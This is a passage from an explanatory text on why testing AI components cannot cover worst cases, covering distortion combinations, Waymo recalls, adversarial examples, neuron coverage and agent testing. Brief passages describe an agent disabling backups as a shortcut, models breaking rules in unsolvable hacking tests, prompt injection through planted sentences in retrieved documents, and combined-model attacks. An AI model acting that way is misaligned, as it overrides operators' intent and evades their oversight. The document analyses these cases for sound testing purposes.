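Even a single word can affect whether a system answers correctly. *MSCR* (2025) used a program to replace one word in each problem, and accuracy fell significantly for nearly all of the twelve language models tested. The models' answers also became much longer. Because the program searched for replacements that would cause errors, the experiment is evidence about bad cases and gives little information about how often ordinary changes of wording cause errors. It does show that testers cannot safely leave wording out of their tests.

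### Mild conditions in combination

Testers who rank each factor correctly can still be wrong about combinations. In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) ran one of the few experiments to cover every combination in a set. They tested an image classifier with 86.7 percent accuracy by applying four distortions to 10,000 images: speckled noise, glass blur, a change of brightness and coarser pixels. Each distortion was either absent or at one of five strengths, which gives $6^4 = 1{,}296$ combinations.

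They then looked for the settings that did the most damage for the least visible change. They measured visible change with *structural similarity*, a standard score for how closely an altered image resembles the original. They listed a setting if no other setting did at least as well on both measures and better on one. Of the 27 settings listed, 18 combined two or more distortions, so a tester who tried each distortion separately would have missed them.

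However, single distortions made the list at a higher rate than combinations. Only 20 of the 1,296 settings contain exactly one distortion, and 9 of those 20 are on the list, compared with 18 of the 1,275 combinations. Most combinations are therefore not especially revealing, and testers cannot tell in advance which ones are.

Testers can save effort by testing only single distortions and pairs, and estimating the rest. For this classifier, that would take 170 tests (20 single distortions and 150 pairs) instead of nearly 1,300. *TestifAI* (2026), from the same research group, proposes such a method and acknowledges that its estimates may be wrong where three or more distortions interact in ways that pairs do not reveal. It is unclear how often this happens. On the list from the classifier experiment, 6 of the 27 settings combined three or four distortions; with a different measure of visible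 change, 16 of 27 did.

Combined distortions don't always do more damage than their separate effects would suggest. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) includes a small pilot experiment on a model that reasons about text in images. For one combination of three distortions, the total damage was 1.45 times the expected amount, but for two others it was 0.93 times. The researchers think the damage may level off once the distortions have destroyed the main visual information. They tested only one model at one level of severity.

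*LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports a case in which two changes together harmed $\pi_{0.5}$ much more than either did alone. Rewording the instruction in the middle of a task did no harm, and the model succeeded in 94.2 percent of runs. A fault from which the robot had to recover lowered the success rate to 65.3 percent. With both changes, the rate was 17.5 percent, although a tester would have expected about 65 percent from the separate results.

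These figures need some caution. All six combinations that include this fault had low success rates. Under a different pair of disturbances, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 73.8 percent of runs, although one of the two alone had reduced its success to 19.8 percent, so the combined tests may not apply each disturbance exactly as the single tests do. The classifier experiment is better evidence because Arif and colleagues used simple distortions and tried every combination.

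### Gates, chains and roadworks

Ordinary objects have also caused failures on public roads. In May 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 driverless cars because some had driven into chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 such collisions between December 2022 and December 2024. Nobody was injured. Waymo had already installed an update on every affected car by the end of 2024, and reported that the update made such collisions much less likely.

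Someone who ranked traffic situations by speed, traffic density and weather would probably put a closed gate near the easy end, because it moves little or not at all and the right response is to stop. Human drivers also hit thin chains, but they are less likely to hit a gate, which is easier to see.

The report leaves the field for the cause blank and attributes the collisions to how the software either detected the object or responded to it, so it doesn't establish that the cars had learned to rely on the wrong feature. Waymo stated that its safety processes had identified the problem before the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened its investigation in May 2024. By then, though, cars had been hitting such barriers on public roads for more than a year.

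A system can detect a hazard and still respond to it wrongly. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. A tester who checked only whether the car detected the water would have recorded a pass.

Roadworks led to another recall in June 2026, which covered 3,871 vehicles according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) explains that a car might enter a freeway construction zone at speed because it failed to recognise the zone, because it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. If the cause was wrong priorities, the car might have passed separate tests with a construction zone and with another hazard, but still failed when it met the two together.

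### People are black boxes too

Demanding so much of AI components may seem unfair. Nobody can read a driver's brain either, yet a person can get a driving licence after a test that takes less than an hour and doesn't cover every junction in every kind of weather.

The driving test can be short because the examiner already has a good response model of people, even if nobody has written it down. The examiner can assume that a candidate who stops for a pedestrian in a red coat would also stop for one in a blue coat, and would not drive off a cliff just because it has no kerb. The examiner also knows what makes driving harder for people, such as darkness, fatigue and distraction. This common sense is a risky guide to AI systems, as Porter and colleagues warn.

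Experience with earlier drivers is another reason to trust the driving test. Koopman and Wagner estimated that in 2015, New York's taxis had one crash causing death or serious injury for every 134 million miles. Records like this are good evidence about the next licensed driver because people resemble one another, but much weaker evidence about a new AI component or the next version of an old one.

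The driving test is only one way to license people. Medical residents work under supervision before they treat patients alone, and Porter and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for military systems that are hard to certify.

An odd blind spot in driving software can endanger more people than one in a human driver, because every car in a fleet that runs the software shares it. Waymo estimated that all 1,212 cars in the gates recall had the defect. But the company could correct all of them with an update, which is impossible with human drivers.

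The objection is right that a rough response model can be enough, and researchers have methods for building one for an AI component. Without such a model, a short test of an AI driver is much weaker evidence than the same test of a human driver.

### Have newer models lost these oddities?

Newer models are clearly less sensitive to some distortions. According to *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), models that answer questions about images cope fairly well with many common distortions, presumably because their training images contained plenty of them. Saxena and colleagues found similar results. Even the strongest JPEG compression, which makes photographs blocky, lowered the Qwen3-VL family's score by only 0.3 points, and the drop was one point or less in 304 of the 378 cases at the mildest severity. But mild glass blur still lowered the scores of all nine models tested.

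The evidence on language models is also mixed. *Cutting Through the Noise* noted in 2024 that sufficiently powerful models can still solve a familiar problem when its numbers change. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later experiment in which changing the numbers noticeably worsened the performance of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. It also covers a study in which reasoning models followed a developer's standing instructions more reliably than other models did, though the gains were uneven.

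The newer robot controllers do better on standard tasks but not always under changed conditions. FastWAM, from 2026, succeeded in 97.8 percent of standard runs, compared with 64.6 percent for the older OpenVLA. When the researchers altered the sensor inputs before the task began, FastWAM's success rate fell to 5.2 percent and OpenVLA's to 34.4 percent. A tester who expected FastWAM to do better on the altered inputs too would have been wrong.

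None of these experiments covers the strongest commercial models of late 2026. Saxena and colleagues tested models with at most 30 billion parameters, and the largest models may no longer have the same weaknesses. But a car or a robot often needs a model small and fast enough to run on board, so results for smaller models remain relevant to many AI components.

Developers can also train a weakness away once they know about it. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* gave $\pi_{0.5}$ extra training on eight tasks under changed conditions, with ten demonstrations per task, and then tested it on other tasks. The model's success rate with an obstacle in the way rose from 19.8 to 96.3 percent. With a shifted camera, it rose only from 8.1 to 20.8 percent. The extra training used these conditions because the paper's own tests had already included them.

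## Abrupt changes between tested inputs and the limits of coverage

Testers who don't know which conditions are hardest can still try to cover the whole set by testing many stimuli and inferring that the component behaves much the same between them. This inference depends on premise 3, that the response changes by no more than a bounded amount between nearby stimuli.

*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (March 2026) argues that AI components often break this premise. The British safety consultancy Adelard wrote it for the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which oversees safety at UK nuclear sites. The report describes the output of an AI model as often "a poorly behaved function of the inputs", with many unexpected results.

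Engineers normally test software at its boundary values. Suppose a program sounds an alarm when the temperature in a cooling circuit exceeds 320°C. Testers try 320 and 321, and perhaps a few extreme readings. They skip the temperatures in between because they know the program treats them all alike. Adelard points out that this relies on testers being able to identify the boundaries and predict the behaviour between them. They may be unable to do either for a network that detects leaks in camera images. No document lists the boundaries the network learned, and AI models can have defects far from any boundary testers would expect.

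If testers can infer nothing about the inputs between those they tested, they must try every possible input to rule out a defect. Adelard illustrates this argument with a sketch rather than measurements from nuclear equipment. The first clear evidence for the argument came from image recognition.

### Adversarial examples

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and other researchers showed that they could change an image classifier's answer by altering an image so slightly that people could not see the difference (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023, *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*). Researchers call such an altered input an *adversarial example*, and the school bus that AlexNet labelled as an ostrich is one. A tester who tried only the original photograph would have recorded a pass and missed the failure on a nearly identical image.

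A simplified calculation shows how invisible changes can have a large effect. Suppose a classifier computes its score for "ostrich" by multiplying the brightness of each pixel by a weight $w_i$ and adding up the results. Someone then changes every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$, always in the direction that raises the score. The score rises by

$$\Delta s = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

If the image has 28 by 28 pixels and all the weights have the same size $w$, the rise is $784\,\varepsilon w$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move the score by only $\sqrt{784}\,\varepsilon w = 28\,\varepsilon w$. The deliberate change moves the score 28 times as far. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three brightness values per pixel, it moves the score 388 times as far. Real networks are more complicated, but the same effect helps explain why a network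 can withstand random noise and still fail after a deliberate change that is no larger.

Ordinary variation can also reverse an output. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) tested DAVE-2, an Nvidia network that steers a car using camera images. The network correctly steered left for one picture of a bend, but steered right, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker version. Testers who had tried that bend in bright sunshine and at dusk could easily have missed this error. The researchers found this example with a computer search for errors, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen on the road.

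Adversarial examples have been hard to eliminate. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) reported that new attacks had broken each published defence within a few weeks. The paper, written by a group that included engineers from Airbus, Renault and Thales, also cited evidence that making a model more robust to such attacks can reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

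Newer models still react strongly to some small changes, such as the single replaced words in *MSCR* (2025) and the mild glass blur that Saxena and colleagues tested in 2026. People can notice both kinds of change, so these results don't measure how common strong reactions to invisible changes still are. But neither kind changes the right answer, and a tester might well have assumed both were too small to matter.

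### How many tests it takes to cover the gaps

Suppose that testers do know how fast the response can change. They can then calculate how many tests would cover every gap.

Suppose stimuli vary in $k$ factors, each running from 0 to 1, and let the distance between two stimuli be the largest difference in any single factor. The component's distance from failure, $d(x)$, changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between stimuli. The testers want to rely on a tolerance of $e$, meaning that the component passes every test with at least $e$ to spare.

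As in the earlier braking example, each test then covers every stimulus within $e/L$ of it. Along one factor, a test covers a stretch of length $2e/L$, so the range from 0 to 1 takes $L/2e$ tests. With $k$ factors, a grid takes

$$N = \left(\frac{L}{2e}\right)^k$$

tests.

For example, let $d(x)$ be the gap in metres between a car and a pedestrian. If $L$ is 10, changing every factor by 1 percent of its range changes the gap by at most 10 centimetres. If the car passes each test with 10 centimetres to spare, $e$ is 0.1, and each factor needs $10/0.2 = 50$ settings.

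| Factors | Tests needed | Time at one test a minute | Time at a million simulated tests a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 minutes | Under a millisecond |
| 3 | 125,000 | 87 days | About 0.1 seconds |
| 5 | 312.5 million | About 590 years | About 5 minutes |
| 10 | About $10^{17}$ | About 190 billion years | About 3,100 years |

If the car passes each test by exactly 10 centimetres, rearranging the tests would not reduce these numbers. Each test covers a cube with sides of $2e/L$, and the cubes have to fill the whole space because the car could fail inside any gap without breaking the bound. Testers can use fewer tests only where the car passes by a wider margin. If the margin were half a metre everywhere, ten settings per factor would be enough, but ten factors would still take ten billion tests.

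Ten factors is also a small number for a component that works with images. If each pixel of a 28-by-28 image is a factor with 50 settings, testing every combination would take about $10^{1332}$ tests.

In practice, testers usually don't know $L$, but an adversarial example can give a lower bound. Suppose a classifier's score on a photograph is 0.9 above the threshold for failure, and the classifier fails after each pixel changes by 0.01. Then $L$ is at least $0.9/0.01 = 90$. In the simplified classifier above, $L$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, so a larger image can increase both $L$ and the number of factors.

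Delseny and colleagues describe methods that calculate an upper bound on $L$ after training, or keep it small during training. But an upper bound can be too loose to help. Engineers can calculate one by multiplying the most that each layer of the network could amplify a difference. If each of 20 layers can at most double it, the bound is $2^{20}$, about a million. The true value may be far lower, because there may be no single change that every layer amplifies by its maximum. With a bound of a million, testers would still need about five million tests for one factor. Proofs about small regions around a single input can be tighter, but they leave the rest of the input space uncovered.

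### Code coverage

Software engineers can't try every input either, so they often measure *code coverage*, the share of a program's lines or branches that their tests have run. Pei and colleagues give the example of a program with a fault that appears only when the input is the hexadecimal number 0xdeadbeef. If the input can be any 32-bit number, a random test has about one chance in 4.3 billion of finding the fault. A coverage tool would show that no test had run the faulty line. A tester could then read the condition for reaching that line and choose the right input.

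Code coverage loses this value for a neural network. The network's code repeatedly multiplies numbers by parameters, adds up the results and applies a simple function to them. It runs the same instructions whether the image shows a pedestrian or an empty road. For most of the networks that Pei and colleagues tested, one randomly chosen input ran 100 percent of the code, so a tester who stopped at full code coverage would have stopped after one test.

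The differences in behaviour come from the parameters. Delseny and colleagues point out that checking each parameter separately would not help, because the output depends on their combined effect.

### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed a replacement in 2017. A network consists of many small units of calculation called *neurons*, each of which combines several numbers and passes on a result, its *activation*. *Neuron coverage* is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold $t$ in at least one test:

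$$\text{NC} = \frac{\text{number of neurons activated above } t \text{ by at least one test}}{\text{total number of neurons}}$$

The single input that ran all of the code covered less than 10 percent of the neurons by this measure, so testers could still try to increase neuron coverage.

Pei and colleagues imagine a network with one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red. The network mistakes a picture of a clown for a car, but random tests could easily miss the error because they are unlikely to include a red nose. Neuron coverage can miss this error too. A picture of an ordinary face and a picture of a red car would together activate both neurons, so both would count as covered even though no test had included a red nose.

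The score also depends on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a six-neuron network in which the same activations produce 67 percent coverage at a threshold of 0 and 17 percent at 0.75.

In their main experiment, they examined whether tests with higher neuron coverage are better. They took two standard methods of generating adversarial examples and added a term that rewarded activating more neurons. By varying the settings, they produced 2,095 sets of tests for eight networks, six that classified images and two that steered a car. They then compared each set's neuron coverage with how often its tests caused errors.

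Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and errors, while 33 showed a negative correlation. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural images, with a negative correlation in 44 of 64 results. The method may explain some of this, because a search that has to activate more neurons can use less of its permitted change to cause errors. Harel-Canada and colleagues stress that they found a lack of correlation, and they don't call neuron coverage useless. But testers can't take a high coverage score as a sign that few faults remain.

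*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests why. Structural coverage criteria divide a network's possible activations into cells and count a cell as covered once one test falls into it. The paper's preliminary experiments found adversarial examples throughout even finely divided cells, whereas natural test images were sparse. A covered cell can therefore still contain failures. One test can represent a whole cell only if the network's response hardly varies within it, which is premise 3.

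Later research has mostly supported these doubts. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, reviewed 89 papers and concluded that increasing this kind of coverage doesn't necessarily help testers find more errors, and that it correlates only weakly with robustness. Results were better for *surprise coverage*, which compares the activations in a test with those from the training examples. In one reviewed study, surprise coverage correlated with finding errors when neuron coverage did not. Guo and colleagues also found that researchers had hardly explored coverage for language models.

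*Neural coverage*, a measure from 2023, avoids thresholds by measuring how widely the activations vary. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding tests can lower the score. Suppose two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, which have a variance of 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the testers now know more.

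The developers of neural coverage dealt with this by ignoring any test that would lower the score. The result therefore depends on the order of the tests. If the tests at +5 and −5 come last, the testers ignore them and the score stays at 100. If they come first, they count, and the score ends at 62.5. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the order alone could lower the score by up to 10.42 percent. The score also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

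A program has separate lines and branches that a tool can count. Kim and colleagues point out that a network has no such natural units, so any set of cells depends on where someone chooses to divide a continuous range. They also object to judging coverage by the number of faults that tests find, because a few strange inputs might reveal many faults but have low coverage if they leave ordinary cases untested. This is a fair defence of coverage as a record of what testers have tried. To draw a conclusion about inputs they haven't tried, testers still need a reason to think that the network responds similarly within each cell.

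### Pairs and triples of factors

Testers can also ignore the inside of the network and count combinations of factors in the stimulus. This is called *combinatorial testing*. In its simplest form, *pairwise* testing, every combination of settings for any two factors appears in at least one test. For fog, darkness and a wet road, four tests are enough instead of eight:

| Test | Fog | Darkness | Wet road |
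|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

The car meets each pair of conditions, but never all three at once.

The savings grow quickly. Ten on-off factors have 1,024 combinations, but six tests cover every pair. In the first test, all ten factors are off. Each factor is then on in three of the other five tests. There are ten ways to choose three tests from five, so each factor can have a different set. Any two sets share at least one test, in which both factors are on, and each set includes a test the other lacks, in which only one factor is on. Covering every triple takes twelve tests.

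Experience with ordinary software supports this approach. According to Chandrasekaran and colleagues, combinations of six or fewer factors can trigger most software failures. Researchers have also applied the method to neural networks, but this pattern in human-written programs may not hold for neural networks. Some of the most revealing settings in the *TESTNAV* experiment combined three or four distortions, and a test set designed to cover every pair of distortions would include those settings only by chance.

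Combinatorial tests also can't cover a factor that the testers left out, or a setting between the ones they chose. Even one setting, such as "fog", stands for countless images. Such settings rely on the assumption that it doesn't matter which value the testers pick within a range. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024) call this the *uniformity hypothesis* in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*. In their braking example, a test at 35 km/h should have the same result as one at 72 km/h, because both are in the range from 30 to 80. Engineers can check such a range against the physics of braking. For DAVE-2, a range called "daylight" could have included both the picture for which it steered correctly and the darker one for which it didn't.

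Wiesbrock and Großmann propose a weaker hypothesis for AI components, that every test within a range has the same probability of failing. A single pass is then weak evidence about the rest of the range. They also used combinations of two, three and four factors to select test images for an object detector, and the results did not reproduce the accuracy its developers stated. Combinatorial tests give rare combinations about as much weight as common ones, so they are useful for finding failures in unusual conditions, but their pass rate doesn't measure how often the component will fail in use.

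### Ordinary software is discontinuous too

Abrupt changes also occur in conventional software, which can handle a billion inputs correctly and crash on the next. The small digital device for which Armstrong and Pissoort counted $2^{48}$ input combinations doesn't need to contain any AI. They also quote 2008 guidance from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body. The guidance warned that successful tests of a computer system generally give engineers little or no information about how it will behave under even slightly different conditions. The 2013 edition omits the sentence containing this warning.

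Neural networks have one advantage over ordinary programs. Most compute scores that change continuously with the input, though sometimes very steeply, while a program's output can jump from one value to another. Pei and colleagues used this continuity in their search for errors.

The advantage of an ordinary program is that testers can often find out where the jumps are. Take Armstrong and Pissoort's device, which has four 8-bit inputs and sixteen switches. Suppose the code shows that the device processes each input and each switch separately and remembers nothing from earlier inputs. Testers can then try all 256 values of each input and both positions of each switch:

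$$4 \times 256 + 16 \times 2 = 1{,}056 \text{ tests}$$

At 100 nanoseconds each, this takes about a tenth of a millisecond instead of 326 days. The testers skip almost all of the 280 trillion combinations because the code justifies it. A neural network usually mixes its inputs from the first layer onward, and there is seldom a comparable justification in its weights for skipping any.

Few real programs are so simple, and testers miss faults in large ones. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite research suggesting that code coverage may not correlate with finding defects even in ordinary software. But if no test has run a line of code, a tester can usually read the conditions for reaching it and work out what to try next. It is much harder to work out what a neuron does, or whether it matters that no test has activated it.

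The temperature alarm's specification also gives the right output at every temperature, so a computer can check millions of results. Adelard points out that if engineers had such a rule for every input to an AI component, they could probably write the program without AI. Simulated scenes can come with the right answers, but testers must then show that the scenes are realistic enough. Without simulation, a person usually has to label each input or review each output. At one a minute, the 125,000 tests for three factors would take one person 260 eight-hour days.

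## Worst cases that are undefined or that change

The worst case for an AI component may be undefined, because nobody has settled which stimuli the system must handle or what counts as failing. Even a well-defined worst case may change as the system or its surroundings change. Testers who use grids and coverage measures assume instead that a worst case exists and that they haven't found it yet.

The worst case $x^*$ depends on the set of stimuli, $S$, and on the distance from failure, $d$. If both are defined and fixed, more searching can bring testers closer to $x^*$. If $S$ has no boundary, or $d$ has no agreed definition, there is no definite $x^*$, and more testing can't find one. If $S$ or $d$ changes over time, the result of a test at $x^*$ applies only to the version and conditions tested.

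| What testers don't know | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Where the worst case is | The shade of daylight in which a network steers into a guardrail | Searching for it |
| What would count as the worst case | The worst possible summary of a night's alarms | Deciding on the set and the failure criterion |
| Whether the old worst case is still the worst | A pedestrian detector after retraining | Testing again, and putting a time limit on results |

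### Tasks without a complete specification

Engineers often use AI for tasks that need human judgement. Adelard points out that in such a task, an input may have no single correct response, or nobody may know precisely what the correct response is. The written requirement therefore stays general.

A requirement to find every person in a camera image doesn't specify whether the network should report a face on a poster, a reflection in a window, or a worker hidden behind a pump except for one boot. The people who labelled the training images had to decide, and they may have decided differently from one another and from the engineer who wrote the requirement. If the network doesn't report the worker behind the pump, testers can't tell from the requirement whether it has failed. Adelard concludes that engineers often cannot identify every possible failure of an AI component.

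To find a worst case, testers must also rank the failures they do recognise. For example, a language model might summarise a night's data for the morning shift at a nuclear plant. Adelard lists wrong information, missing information and bias among the possible failures of such systems. One summary might give the wrong pressure for a pump, another might leave out an alarm that sounded briefly, and a third might mention the alarm in its last line, where a busy operator could miss it. Experienced engineers could reasonably disagree about which is worst, and until they agree, the worst case is undefined.

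Correct behaviour can also look like failure. According to Adelard, an autonomous system may plan an effective but unconventional sequence of actions whose first steps are indistinguishable from a fault, so a supervisor stops it.

Testers don't always need a complete specification, though. A car that hits a pedestrian has failed by any sensible criterion, and $d$ can be the distance in metres between the car and the pedestrian. Testers can then look for the worst case of that one requirement without defining good driving, but the result covers only that requirement.

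### Two failure criteria for one door

Two sensible failure criteria can pick different worst cases for the same system. Suppose a network compares the face at a door with the stored photograph of the badge's owner and computes a similarity score between 0 and 1. The door opens if the score is at least 0.80. These scores are invented:

| Person at the door | Score in good light | Score in dim light |
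|---|---|---|
| Owner of the badge | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Owner, wearing a mask | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Owner's sibling with the badge | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Stranger with the badge | 0.30 | 0.15 |

For a security manager, the door fails if it opens for anyone except the owner, so the worst case is the sibling in good light, whose score is 0.03 too high. A safety manager needs staff to reach equipment in an emergency, so for them the door fails if it stays shut for the owner. The worst case is then the masked owner in dim light, whose score is 0.18 too low.

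The worst lighting also differs between the two criteria. Dim light lowers every score, which makes it harder for the owner to get in but keeps the sibling out. Testers who assumed that poor light is always the worst case, and tested only in it, would never see the door open for the sibling.

Adelard notes that developers can bias such systems towards the safer error, and mentions a face-recognition system that leans towards denying access. Whether denying access is safer depends on what the system protects. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would keep the sibling out, but the masked owner would score 0.23 below it, and the unmasked owner would be shut out in dim light.

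Testers could put both errors on one scale by multiplying the excess score of an intruder by a weight $w$. The sibling is then the worst case if

$$0.03\,w > 0.18, \quad \text{that is, if } w > 6.$$

The site's managers have to choose the value of $w$, because it expresses how much worse an intruder is than a locked-out worker, and no test can determine that. Alternatively, testers can keep the criteria separate and run a worst-case test for each, much as aircraft engineers test every critical loading condition. This works for the door because it has only two criteria, both easy to state.

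### Judging the result or the steps

Testers face a similar choice with AI *agents*. An agent works towards a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as databases, search engines or other programs. Testers can judge it by the result it reaches or by the steps it took. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) points out that grading only the result can hide unsafe actions along the way.

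Suppose an agent tidies up a database correctly, but first switches off the backups to save time. It passes if testers judge the result and fails if they judge the steps. The choice of criterion can also change which task is the worst case. It may be a task that is too difficult for the agent if testers judge the result, or an easy task with a tempting shortcut if they judge the steps.

Developers sometimes have a second language model read all those steps and judge them using written grading instructions. Richard and colleagues cite research in which such judges changed their verdicts when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. In another study they cite, changing an agent's written reasoning, but none of its actions, raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 percent. If rewording the criterion changes what counts as a failure, the worst case isn't stable,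 so Richard and colleagues consider these judges better suited to exploring and sorting results than to certifying a system.

### An open set of stimuli

The set of stimuli can be as open-ended as the criterion. In 2026, after security incidents involving its models, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned of such severe misalignment (behaviour at odds with the developer's intent). It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted scope.

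Testers who rank hacking exercises by difficulty would naturally include only exercises that can be solved within the rules. A model that does well on the hardest of these may still break the rules when an exercise has no permitted solution. The new test covers such exercises, but nobody has a list of the other cases that testing still misses.

Sorting stimuli or actions into classes doesn't necessarily reveal the worst case. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that recommends where military units should go. It proposes moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main force, an hour before that force goes into action. A tester who sorts proposals by type would file both under "move a unit" and might examine only the harmless one.

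Testers can make the worst case definite by narrowing their claims. Richard and colleagues recommend trusting an agent only for a stated role in a stated context, an idea they take from the operational design domains of automated cars. They acknowledge that the idea transfers imperfectly. Engineers can list road types, weather and speeds in advance, but an enemy will try to create situations that nobody listed.

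### What retraining does to the worst case

When testers find a failure, developers often add examples of it to the training data and retrain the component. Adelard warns that retraining changes the component's behaviour on all inputs, including those it already handled correctly, and is likely to introduce new errors.

A simple invented model shows how this happens. A car adds up the weights of the features it detects in the road ahead and brakes if the total exceeds 0.5. There are three features, each with a weight of 0.2: vertical bars, metal, and dark lines on the road surface. A closed gate has bars and metal, so it scores 0.4 and the car drives into it. The shadow of some railings has bars and dark lines, so it also scores 0.4, and the car correctly drives on.

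Now the developers train the model on pictures of gates. Training raises the weights of a gate's features, bars and metal, from 0.2 to 0.4 each. The gate scores 0.8, and the car brakes. But the shadow, which also has bars, now scores 0.6, and the car brakes hard on an empty road.

In general, suppose that training on an input with features $a_i$ adds $\eta a_i$ to each weight, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The score of any other input, with features $b_i$, then changes by

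$$\Delta s = \eta \sum_i a_i b_i.$$

The change is zero only if the sum is zero, as it is when the two inputs have no features in common. Developers could prevent the new error by adding shadows to the training data, but only if someone had thought to include them.

This spreading also makes training useful, because without it a repair would work only for the gates in the training pictures. After extra training on eight tasks, the robot controller $\pi_{0.5}$ became much better at getting past obstacles in other tasks.

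The old worst-case test loses its value once the component passes it. Developers have just trained the component on that kind of stimulus, so it is probably no longer the hardest. In the example, the component failed on the gate before retraining and fails on the shadow afterwards. A test suite made up of past failures would miss the shadow.

When engineers change conventional software, they predict which parts the change can affect and retest them. Adelard considers such predictions infeasible for all but the simplest AI models, so testers have to repeat far more of their work, possibly including hazard analysis. Adelard bases this on how training works and gives no measurements of how often a repair creates a new failure. Light retraining may leave nearly every output unchanged, but testers can't tell in advance which ones will change.

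The worst case can also change while the parameters stay the same. For example, a slowly deteriorating camera sends different images to an unchanged network. Developers can prepare for this by training on more varied data, but Adelard notes that the component may then be less accurate under current conditions. Components that keep learning in use are even harder to test, because tests of the current version don't apply to later versions. Adelard would restrict them to uses where any future behaviour would be tolerable.

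### Inputs that arise during a run

In June 2026 the US military launched Agent Network, a project in which AI agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present options to commanders. The announcement promised rigorous testing. Richard and colleagues examined how much confidence existing test methods could provide in agents used this way. They extracted 240 test practices from 26 public documents, focusing on the US, the UK and NATO. They identified eight assumptions behind these practices about the system under test, and concluded that agents weaken every one.

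One of the eight is that testers can specify the system's inputs when they design the test. For an image classifier they can, because the tester chooses the image. An agent collects most of its input for itself:

$$a_t = \pi(x_0, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}), \qquad x_t = E_t(a_t)$$

The tester chooses only the task and starting situation, $x_0$. At each step $t$, the agent applies its decision rule, $\pi$, to everything it has received so far and chooses an action $a_t$, such as a database query. The environment, $E_t$, then returns the next input, $x_t$. $E$ has a subscript because the same query may return something different later. If the agent chooses among ten sources at each of eight steps, there are $10^8$, or 100 million, possible sequences of sources for a single task, not counting differences in what the sources contain.

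Richard and colleagues give the example of an agent that tracks the ships and aircraft around a naval task group. It chooses which sensors to query based on where it judges its information to be incomplete. Suppose testers want to know whether a storm makes the tracking less accurate. The agent may query different sensors in a storm than in calm weather, so if accuracy drops, testers can't easily separate the effect of the storm from the effect of the agent's choice of sensors.

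Text that an agent retrieves can also act as an instruction. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it looks up as one stream of text, so an attacker can redirect the agent by planting a sentence in a document. Checking the document's format and length would not detect this.

Testers can regain some control by limiting the agent's tools and putting it in a simulated setting where every source has fixed content. A worst case then exists within that setting, but a passing result holds in real use only if the same limits apply there. Testers can also record everything the agent receives during a run and replay it later to help find out why the run went wrong. The recording doesn't show what the agent would have received if it had made a different choice.

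An agent with a memory can change without a software update. In another naval example, the agent carries its picture of the situation from one watch to the next. That picture mixes sensor observations with the agent's inferences from them, so the officer taking over can't tell which is which. The agent's later behaviour depends on these stored inferences, which didn't exist when testers examined it. But its version number hasn't changed since the test, so no rule requires another test.

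Richard and colleagues therefore want test results to expire under defined conditions. They also suggest keeping a frozen copy of the agent as certified, running it on a sample of live inputs, and comparing its behaviour with that of the agent in service. A growing difference would be a reason to test again, even if nobody had declared a change.

Most of these conclusions come from reasoning about agents and test methods. Richard and colleagues ran no experiments, and they acknowledge that classified programmes may already deal with some of the problems. They cite more direct evidence on another of the eight assumptions, that tests of the parts carry over to the whole. In a 2024 experiment, an attacker who used two models together obtained unsafe outputs 43 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent when attacking either model alone.

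### Models that outsiders can modify

Some developers publish a model's parameters, so anyone can download the model and train it further. These *open-weight* models have no fixed worst case for misuse, because someone may later train a more harmful version.

Let $B$ be the effort that an outsider can afford, $M(B)$ the set of modified versions they could produce with it, and $c(m)$ the harmful capability of version $m$. The worst case is

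$$W(B) = \max_{m \in M(B)} c(m).$$

More effort can only add versions to the set, so $W$ never falls as $B$ rises. $W$ can also rise while $B$ stays the same, as training methods improve and computing gets cheaper. The question of how dangerous the model could become has no definite answer unless $B$ is stated.

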